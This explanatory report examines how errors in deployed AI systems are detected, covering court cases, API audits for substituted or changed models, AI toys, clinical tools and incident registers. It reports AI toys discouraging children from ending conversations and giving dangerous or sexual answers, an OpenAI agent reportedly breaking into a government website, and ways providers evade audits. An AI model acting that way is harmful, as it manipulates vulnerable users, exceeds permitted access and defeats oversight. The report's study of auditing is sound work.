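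OpenAI had little chance of noticing the invented references, since Microsoft doesn't pass its cloud customers' traffic on to OpenAI. Microsoft might have processed the references, but it would have had to look them up to know they were false. Deloitte could have done that with a library search, and so could the department before it published the report.

The failure came to light because the government put the report on a public website, where an expert in the subject read it. In November 2025, Fortune reported that Deloitte had delivered another report with fabricated research, this time to a government in Canada. Consultancies also write many reports that only the client sees. The client may know less about the subject than Rudge did, and may prefer to have errors corrected quietly rather than reported in the news.

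### A disputed decision in court

People affected by an automated decision may know that something is wrong but be unable to show that software caused it. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, is defending a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool, which isn't a language model, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

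The estates of Gene Lokken and another patient allege in their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict tool to override doctors' judgements, despite knowing that it had a 90% error rate. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, after which his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

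Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. For 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The error rate would be 0.18% if all the unappealed denials were correct and 99.98% if they were all wrong. The appeals alone can't narrow this range, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

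A high reversal rate also isn't evidence against the tool in particular. Potter reports that private Medicare insurers as a group denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. A US Senate investigation provides better evidence of a change. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), investigators found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account but doesn't by itself establish that the extra denials were wrong.

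UnitedHealth can find errors more easily than a typical deployer because it owns the company that built the tool and has records of denials and appeals. But according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set a goal to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. If staff meet such a goal, actual stays will match the predictions even when the predictions are too short, so UnitedHealth could be misled by its own records.

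Outsiders have learned about the tool slowly. UnitedHealth began using it in July 2019, and the lawsuit followed STAT's reporting in 2023. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the court dismissed some claims but let two proceed. Those two depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the tool works, what it was meant to achieve and what the company's AI Review Board had discussed about it. UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code.

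The court hasn't decided whether the allegations are true. In August 2026, expert reports and the decision on whether the case can proceed as a class action were still to come, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). Georgetown Law lists a new scheduling order from September 18.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began letting a computer system called MiDAS decide on its own whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The agency took money from the pay and tax refunds of those accused. MiDAS also searched six years of earlier claims, so some accusations concerned payments from as far back as 2007.

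Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the system had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015, and that an initial state review found a 93% error rate. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* specifies that the 93% applied to findings no human had reviewed. The state had confirmed more than 20,000 false findings by early 2017, and the University of Michigan (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused.

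The accused could recognise a false accusation better than anyone, because they knew whether they had committed fraud, but many couldn't contest it in time. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice to people it accused, who then missed the deadline to appeal. The fraud finding stood in only 8% of the cases that reached an appeal.

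The error rate was 92% in appeals and 93% in the state's review. This close match is a reason not to dismiss the 90% figure for nH Predict, but nobody could have known that the Michigan appeals were representative until the state reviewed the cases.

Correcting the failure took much longer than discovering it. Some of the accused sued in 2015. In October 2022, after seven years of litigation, the state agreed to pay $20 million (State of Michigan, 2022). A judge gave final approval 15 months later, more than ten years after MiDAS began making accusations. The state acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*). A review of even 100 random cases in the first month would very probably have exposed a 93% error rate.

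### Why known cases can't give a rate

| Case | Where it failed | How long it lasted | Who noticed | Could the developer have found it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Chat, coding agent and API | Up to six weeks | Users, through feedback and public posts | Yes, by testing its live servers |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Coding agent and agent toolkit | 34, 15 and 4 days for the three changes | Users, in the same way | Yes, with broader tests |
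| LiteLLM, 2026 | Integrator's software | 6 days | Customers, from costs and cache rates | Unlikely for Anthropic, but the integrator could have |
| Copilot, 2026 | Office assistant | About four weeks | Customers, who told Microsoft | Yes, Microsoft could have, with a labelled test email |
| Deloitte, 2025 | Consultant's report | About three months | An outside academic, through the press | No for OpenAI, but Deloitte could have |
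| nH Predict (alleged) | Insurance decisions | In dispute | Patients, journalists and lawyers | Yes, from a random review of denials |
| MiDAS, 2013–2015 | Benefit decisions | Nearly two years | The accused, their lawyers and the state auditor | Yes, the state could have, from a random review |

In every case, someone could compare the result with information from outside the system, such as a bill, a policy, a library catalogue or knowledge of their own conduct. None of the cases involves a language model that put a plausible but wrong value into a field that only another program read. That could mean such failures are rare, or that people rarely find them.

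We can't tell from the number of known cases whether automated pipelines fail less often than public products or whether their failures are found less often. Suppose people know of eight failures in public products and two in pipelines. If they find 40% of failures in both places, there were 20 failures in public products and five in pipelines. If they find 40% in public products but only 1% in pipelines, there were 20 in public products and 200 in pipelines.

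The durations in the table have a similar bias. A list compiled in December 2026 can include a fault that began that year only if someone found it within months. It leaves out recent faults that will take five years to find, so recent cases make discovery look faster than it is.

Companies also choose what to publish. In a 2025 account of bugs in its infrastructure, Anthropic said it doesn't usually share that much technical detail. If a developer fixes a similar bug and tells nobody, there is no case to report, so the companies with the most known failures may be the most open.

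Case reports are good evidence that failures can be discovered in particular ways. Anthropic's two postmortems show that a developer's own tests don't catch everything, and the LiteLLM report shows that people sometimes notice faults in business traffic. But estimating how often outputs are wrong requires checking a sample chosen without regard to who complained.

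## Outside tests of APIs and of products with models built in

Researchers, journalists and consumer groups can choose what to check instead of waiting for complaints. The failures they can find depend on their access. Some can only send requests to an API, while others buy a product, obtain a deployer's records, or build their own version of the application with the same model.

### Comparing an API with a reference model

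An insurer that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company can't see which version the company is running. The company may have fine-tuned the model (trained it further) or quantized it (stored its numbers at lower precision to save memory and computing power). Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such changes that uses only text from the API and from a trusted copy of the model.

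The tester sends the same prompts to both many times. In the main experiments, the prompts were 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles, and the model had to continue each one. The tester then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. This gives three averages: A for pairs of reference answers, B for pairs of API answers, and C for pairs with one answer from each source. The distance between the two sources is

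D = A + B − 2C

If both sources run the same model in the same way, the three averages should be nearly equal and D should be close to zero. If instead A is 12, B is 20 and C is 10, then D is 12 + 20 − 20 = 12. To judge whether chance could produce a value this large, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates D, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

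With ten answers per prompt, the test detected quantization and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text) at a median rate of 77.4%. It detected the mildest quantization, to 16-bit precision, much less often. It could also detect extra training on computer code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models from nine providers (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider). They counted an endpoint as different only if its output differed from that of both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of the model. Eleven of the 31 did, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine providers, Fireworks and Together, had disclosed optimisations that change the output. All of Together's endpoints passed. Liang, a co-author,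 co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

A difference from the reference isn't necessarily a failure. Perplexity's answers were unusually alike. In one example, three continuations of the same text all named the same publisher and year, while the reference model's varied. An insurer might prefer that consistency. On a coding task, endpoints whose text differed more also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the correlation was only moderate (R² = 0.39). An endpoint that passes the test can still misread the note about the healed back if Meta's original model misreads it too.

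### Detecting substituted models

Some providers can profit by charging for an expensive model and running a cheaper one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how well tests detect this when the provider tries to hide it. The programs they trained to tell a quantized model's text from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The test from Gao and colleagues did no better than chance when the quantized version wrote only 20% of the answers. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

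Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method was reliable against a determined provider. They favoured confidential computing with remote attestation, and in their test the protected hardware reduced total output by less than 3% when the machine handled 64 requests at once. OpenAI is also working on this approach for Private Safety Processing. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses cryptographic proofs to check a small fraction of requests, which reduces throughput by less than 1%. But providers have to agree to install such systems, and providers with something to hide are the least likely to agree.

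Newer tests that use only the text do better than the ones Cai and colleagues tried. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask models for obscure facts with numerical answers. Common facts don't help because other models also answer correctly, and a model's answers about the most obscure facts vary from one attempt to the next. A model answers questions between these extremes consistently, often with a wrong number that other models don't give. The auditor uses the official API to find such questions, puts them to the reseller, and counts the disagreements. The reseller fails if there are more disagreements than the official model's own inconsistency can explain. Among 16 models, this method detected all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons without a substitution.

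The method also works with system prompts, which every business product has. Fang and colleagues compared endpoints that served the advertised model under six settings, most of which gave the model a role such as customer support or medical triage. The test from Gao and colleagues wrongly reported a different model in 29 of 30 trials, while the new method did so in none.

It is still weak when a reseller substitutes only some of the answers. In simulations, the substitute had to handle between 15% and 55% of requests, depending on the models, before the auditor had a 95% chance of noticing. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* gives a formula for the number of requests an auditor needs, which for 95% confidence is roughly

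requests needed = 3 ÷ (share of requests substituted × share of substitute answers that give it away)

In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a test flagged 42% of the answers that a heavily quantized version of a very small model gave to one question. If that version answered one request in ten, an auditor would need about 72 requests to detect it, by the rule of three. On another question, the test flagged 6% of answers, hardly above its false-alarm rate of about 5%, so the auditor could learn almost nothing from that question.

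Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use even simpler prompts, such as a request for a random number, because models differ in which numbers they pick most often. Their audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. It detects full substitution at high rates, but an honest provider can also fail, because the test can't distinguish a different model from the same model with a changed or hidden system prompt or an added tool.

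These sample sizes are too small for faults like Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025, which at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. An audit of 250 requests would have included about two misrouted ones. Even if 42% of the misrouted answers had been recognisable, an audit would have needed about 890 requests according to the formula, and more to allow for false alarms.

### What audits of resellers have found

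In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs". These resellers offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in countries where the developers don't sell them, and don't document where the answers come from. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

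The researchers tested 24 endpoints at three of these services. Eleven failed a check of the model's identity, and three more differed substantially from the official model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues note that a mismatch is evidence that a service substituted another model, but not proof. Whatever the cause, the drop in accuracy would matter to a customer who relied on the medical answers.

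Fang and colleagues found problems at 7 of 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models. On one platform, the model sold as Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with the reference on 43.8% of questions, while the genuine model disagreed with its own earlier answers on 1.3%. For the same advertised model, average disagreement was about 16% on the low price tiers and 5% to 8% on the higher ones.

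None of these percentages is an estimate for business use in general. Zhang and colleagues excluded documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure and OpenRouter. A large insurer is unlikely to buy from an anonymous reseller, but a small integrator looking for a discount might, and its customers would have no reason to suspect that it had.

A few newer tests are closer to how businesses use models. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools an agent chooses rather than the text it writes. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) mentions the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which checks other companies' deployments of one family of models.

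### Watching for unannounced changes

Even customers with an honest provider need to know when the model changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. Some APIs return, with each token, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely candidates. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and record these numbers. Because the numbers vary between requests, the test compares their averages over time. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and checking one endpoint every hour costs about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

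Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, but they can't be sure how many of the changes were real because nobody confirmed any of them.

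The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an insurer that tested its pipeline in March would have about a 19% chance of running a changed model by June. The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year, and OpenAI had none across 19 endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the original files.

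Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the output text. It looks for prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly equally likely. At the lowest randomness setting, the model alternates between the two tokens, and a tiny change to the model can break the tie so that only one of them appears. The researchers tried this on 131 endpoints from 34 providers and found suitable prompts for most of them. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

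Both methods detect changes but don't show whether the answers have got better or worse. A provider would set off the same alarm by fixing a fault as by introducing one.

### Toys off the shelf

Testers who buy a finished product get the model together with the maker's instructions and filters. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought four toys that hold conversations with children. Companies market such toys for ages 3 to 12. Some of the four talked in depth about sexual topics or told the testers where a child could find matches or knives. Two sometimes discouraged the testers from ending the conversation, and one surprised them by joining a nearby conversation.

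The worst results came from Kumma, a teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. Combs (2025) reports that it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexually explicit subjects in conversations of more than ten minutes. Murray and colleagues found that one toy raised sexual ideas that the testers hadn't mentioned.

Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. After PIRG published its findings in November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access for violating its policies, as Michigan Public (2025) reported within a week. FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma. It then suspended sales of all its products and began a company-wide safety audit, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*. After updating its software, FoloToy quoted a PIRG follow-up that called the toy "better behaved". Combs notes that PIRG's wider concerns about AI toys remained.

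An adult could easily recognise these failures, but the usual listener is a small child. A four-year-old may not know that a toy bear shouldn't explain how to light a match, and a parent in another room won't hear it. The conversations passed through OpenAI's model, yet the suspension came only after a consumer group had bought the toy and talked to it.

Four toys are too few to estimate how common such failures are. The testers also deliberately steered some conversations towards dangerous subjects, so the results show what the toys could say but not how often children hear it. Still, buying and testing a product is the quickest way to get evidence about the whole product, and this evidence was clear enough for both companies to act within days.

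### Hospital records

The best-known studies based on a deployer's records concern older prediction software, not language models. In 2018, the medical-records company Epic released a program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model identified 33% of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. It also raised alerts for 18% of all the stays, many of them false alarms. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors hadn't given them antibiotics in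 time.

Other hospitals got different results. One common measure is the AUC, the chance that the program gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Michigan study found 0.63, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies. A hospital therefore can't assume that a good result elsewhere applies to its own patients.

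Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays in four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a threshold copied from one hospital could be badly wrong at the next.

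Healthcare organisations have been slow to replace the old version. In August 2025, more than 100 were still using it, and 95 were using the new one. All four health systems in the 2026 evaluation had relied on the old version for live alerts until they switched. One of them, the University of Michigan, switched in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published the poor results.

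*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used one hospital's records to study a program that selects patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, and had 26.3% more chronic illnesses at the score that led to automatic enrolment. The program had been designed to predict healthcare costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.

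The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a company that compared its predictions with actual spending would have found little wrong. The researchers could see the bias because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results. They estimated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developer confirmed the problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a revised version, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. That figure comes from an experiment, not from records of hospitals using the revised version.

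### Rebuilding medical transcription

Researchers without access to a product or its records can run the underlying model on similar material. Many transcription products use Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech-to-text model. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran it on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke.

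*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that about 1% of the Whisper transcripts studied by Koenecke and colleagues contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these passages harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied false authority. In one clip, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that the boy had killed a number of people. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses.

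These figures don't directly give a rate for doctors' appointments. People with aphasia pause more than most speakers, which probably raises the rate per clip. But an appointment is much longer than a clip, so there are more chances for invented text to appear. If an appointment contained as much speech as 60 clips, and each independently had a 1% chance of containing invented text, 45% of appointments would contain some.

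In October 2024, the Associated Press reported on a medical transcription product that the company Nabla had built on Whisper. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using it. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language and said it was working on the problem of invented text. The product deleted the original recordings, for what the company called data safety reasons. A doctor could still check a note against memory soon after the appointment, but anyone who questioned it a month later would have nothing to compare it with. Without the recordings, an outside researcher couldn't measure the error rate, even with the hospital's consent.

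Newer speech models have the same weakness. In an experiment cited by *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several more recent systems on noise, and strong ones still wrote text for 25% to 29% of the files. The researchers' own system did so for 4.5%, so the problem can be reduced. Whisper's errors can also spread to other models, because developers have trained some newer models on its transcripts.

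Medical scribes add another step, in which a language model turns the transcript into a clinical note. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from such notes. The clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%, and classed 44% of the inventions as major. They compared the notes with transcripts, so an error that the speech model had already made would have counted as correct.

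Lukac and colleagues (2025) tested scribes in real use for *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigning 238 physicians to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual way of writing notes. Physicians with either product reported noticing clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild safety event. These results are reassuring about harm over two months, but they include only the errors that busy physicians noticed. Having a clinician check every sentence, as Asgari and colleagues did, would give a better estimate of the number of errors.

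### How the designs compare

| What the tester has | What the tester can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Whether the model matches a reference or has changed | The customer's prompts and data, and what its software does with the answer |
| The finished product | What a user sees or hears, with the maker's instructions and filters in place | How often failures occur in ordinary use, and products that only businesses can buy |
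| A deployer's records | Outputs alongside real outcomes | Deployers that refuse access, and anything they didn't record or have deleted |
| The same model and similar material | Error rates against a known right answer | The product's own prompts, adaptations and checks |

Anyone can afford to repeat API tests every hour, but the tests would reveal little about the insurer's error. A tester could find out that the model behind the claims pipeline changed in May without learning that it now treats "healed" as "continuing". The error might also depend on the insurer's own instructions, which the tester doesn't have.

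Outside testers could study the toys by buying them, because shops sell them to anyone. To get claims software, they would have to negotiate with the vendor and often sign a contract that restricts testing or publishing the results.

With the insurer's records, a researcher could compare the pre-existing-condition field with the doctor's notes in a random sample of claims and calculate an error rate. This is the only one of the four designs that could also show what happened to the claimants. But the insurer has to agree, and an insurer that suspects a problem has good reasons to refuse. The results also come late. The Michigan study appeared three years after Epic released its first sepsis program, and the evaluation in four health systems appeared four years after Epic released the second. Companies now replace language models within months, so a study that took that long would describe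 a model that many customers had stopped using.

A researcher could avoid the need for consent by rebuilding the pipeline, much as Lieberthal and colleagues did with invented claims. They could easily write 1,000 medical notes that mention healed injuries and count how often a model gets them wrong. The test would take days, and its result would apply to any insurer that used the model in a similar way. It wouldn't show how often such notes occur in real files or whether a particular insurer's checks catch the error.

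An insurer can combine these designs more easily than an outsider, because it has its own prompts, claims and outcomes. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their cheap hourly test as a trigger for more thorough checks. The insurer could keep a few hundred old claims with answers its staff have checked, and run them through the pipeline again whenever the test detects a change. If some of those claims mention healed injuries, the insurer could find out the same day if a new version of the model misread them.

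## Surveys of organisations and registers of incidents

Most organisations that check their own AI systems publish nothing about the results. Researchers can survey them or study incident registers, which collect failures that somebody has already noticed.

### Teams that build agents

The most detailed survey of how organisations check deployed systems is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It covers agents, systems in which a model works through a task in several steps and uses other software. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey responses from people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. They found respondents through Berkeley events, an online course and professional networks, and made every question optional.

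One question was about how teams evaluate their agents, and respondents could choose several answers. The most common answer, at 74%, was human checking, in which experts, operators or end users validate outputs. Fifty-two percent used a model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 people answered, so the 74% is 23 people. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere between about 57% and 86%. The paper's abstract also says the 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but the question shows only which methods teams use, not which they rely on most.

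In the interviews, every team that used a model as a judge also had people review outputs. In this arrangement, the judge gives each answer a confidence score, and experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample can catch a mistake like the false "yes" about the healed back, which a model may make with full confidence, but it turns up rare errors slowly. If the hypothetical insurer had 10 such mistakes among 10,000 confident entries a month and experts read 5% of those entries, they would come across one mistake every two months on average.

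Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with known right answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. One team, whose agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, learns of errors only through later consequences, such as lost money or delays for patients. Another team kept old models running because newer ones broke its workflow.

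Of 67 systems, about 52% mainly served employees, 40% served customers and 8%, or about five systems, passed their output to other software. This suggests that agents without a human reader were unusual in 2025. But the share of systems is a poor guide to how many outputs go unread, because one pipeline can produce more output than dozens of staff assistants do. Builders of a program that fills in fields from a claim file may also have had no reason to take part in the survey, because such a program may not count as an agent.

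The sample probably makes practice look more careful than it is. A team with an abandoned or embarrassing system is less likely to answer a 47-question survey, and some companies forbid interviews. Amazon, Google, IBM and other companies supported the research with gifts, and some of the researchers work at IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

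### Employees who use AI at work

Workers reported on their own behaviour in a much larger survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey led it with KPMG, a consultancy, and collected the answers between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that more than 32,000 of the respondents were workers and that 58% of employees intentionally use AI at work.

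TechInformed reports that 66% of employees rely on AI output without checking its accuracy, and that many make mistakes in their work as a result of using AI. Nearly half admit to breaking company policy, for instance by uploading sensitive information to public tools. More than half hide their use of AI, often presenting its output as their own, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Are your employees lying to you?*

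News reports differ in how they word the main finding. Desmarais (2025) wrote for Euronews that most employees admit they don't fact-check AI results before using them. That wording suggests a habit, but someone who skipped a check only once could also say they had relied on unchecked output. Suppose 100 workers use AI equally often, and 34 of them check everything. If the other 66 skip one check in 20, about 3% of all outputs go unchecked, compared with 66% if they never check.

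People tend to understate behaviour that might get them into trouble, so the true shares may be higher. But KPMG sells companies advice on managing AI, and evidence of careless employees helps it do so. The answers are also almost two years old, and the tools and company rules have changed since.

Pan and colleagues asked builders how they evaluate a particular system, while the Melbourne study surveyed employees about any AI they use, which may explain why the two surveys seem to disagree about checking. Both sets of answers can also be true of the same workplace. If a team counts its end users as the human check, and those users often accept what they see, the team can honestly report human evaluation of outputs that nobody has verified.

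This is harder to correct when workers hide their use of AI. If an insurance adjuster secretly uses a chatbot to summarise a file, a supervisor who finds a mistake will blame the adjuster. The insurer won't count the mistake as an AI failure, however good its records are.

### What companies disclose about failures

Neither survey shows how many AI incidents a typical firm has had. A more recent survey comes closer because it covers failures that employers recognised. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* carries a summary, dated November 2026, of a survey by SHL, a company that sells hiring assessments. According to the summary, 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI were later asked to return because the AI had not performed as expected. SHL has an interest in hiring, and the figure can't show how many bad outputs an employer tolerated before asking someone back.

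Company reports to investors are another possible source. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It counts an incident as covered if the company's filing disclosed that type of risk. A general warning that AI may make mistakes could therefore count as covering an incident, even if the filing didn't adequately describe what happened.

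Another limit of this design is that its incidents come from databases that depend on media coverage, so the comparison starts with failures the public already knows about. The design also leaves out private companies, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. A survey of randomly chosen firms could avoid both problems by asking each firm how many AI errors it found in the past year, how it found them and how many outputs it checked.

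### Registers built from news

The AI Incident Database indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in real use. Anyone can submit a report, but most reports are news articles. Editors combine reports of the same event into one numbered entry. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) quotes one of the editors, Daniel Atherton, who calls all the world's reporting "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

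*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists five filters between a failure and an entry in an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it, and the database must then pick up the report. Dramatic harm to a vocal, English-speaking consumer is likely to pass all five. The paper contrasts this with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem.

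The healed-back error would usually be stopped at the first or second filter. If an adjuster found it and the record stayed in the insurer's files, it would be stopped at the fourth.

The editors' work also affects what enters the database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, almost always from English-language articles. One energetic contributor may supply most of the reports on an incident. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes searches of Balkan news to correct the language bias. As a result, the 109 entries added between February and April 2026 include several Bulgarian and Croatian scams from 2023 and 2024. Their appearance doesn't mean that such scams increased in 2026.

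Trends in reported incidents are hard to interpret because the counts depend partly on media coverage. Reported incidents rose 50% a year between 2022 and 2024, according to Booth, but Atherton attributes part of the rise to greater media interest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that journalists may stop covering individual failures as AI becomes routine, so the count could fall while failures increase.

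The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates its search for AI incidents. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which could. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and each event gets the label most common among its articles. By November 2026, the monitor had about 18,935 entries.

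Automation lets the OECD cover far more news than volunteers could, but the software can find a failure only after a journalist has reported it. The monitor also suits sudden events better than slow discoveries, because it collects articles for four days after an event, and later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A story like that of Michigan's fraud system, which came out over years through audits and lawsuits, could become several entries.

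Register entries also contain much less than an investigator would need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level descriptions, while developers and deployers can collect detailed records of their own systems and keep them private. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, which makes it hard to connect entries that share a cause.

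### Counting entries by deployment

Published counts sort incidents by deployer, theme or harm, but not by whether the output came from a public chatbot, a staff tool or an automated pipeline. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counts entries by deployer and finds the most for Tesla (39) and Facebook (36). The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. Atherton sorts the 109 entries from early 2026 by harm. Scams, political fakes and sexual abuse with synthetic media make up 49 of them, or 45%. Most of these 49 involve people misusing AI that worked as they intended.

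The OECD's monitor has labels that look more promising, including the system's level of autonomy and the business function it served. Of 16 consecutive entries dated November 9 and 10, 2026, seven have an autonomy label and seven have a business function label. Only two are labelled with the highest level of autonomy. One is about an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website, and the other is about a proposed Bulgarian system for reviewing disability decisions, which hadn't yet harmed anyone.

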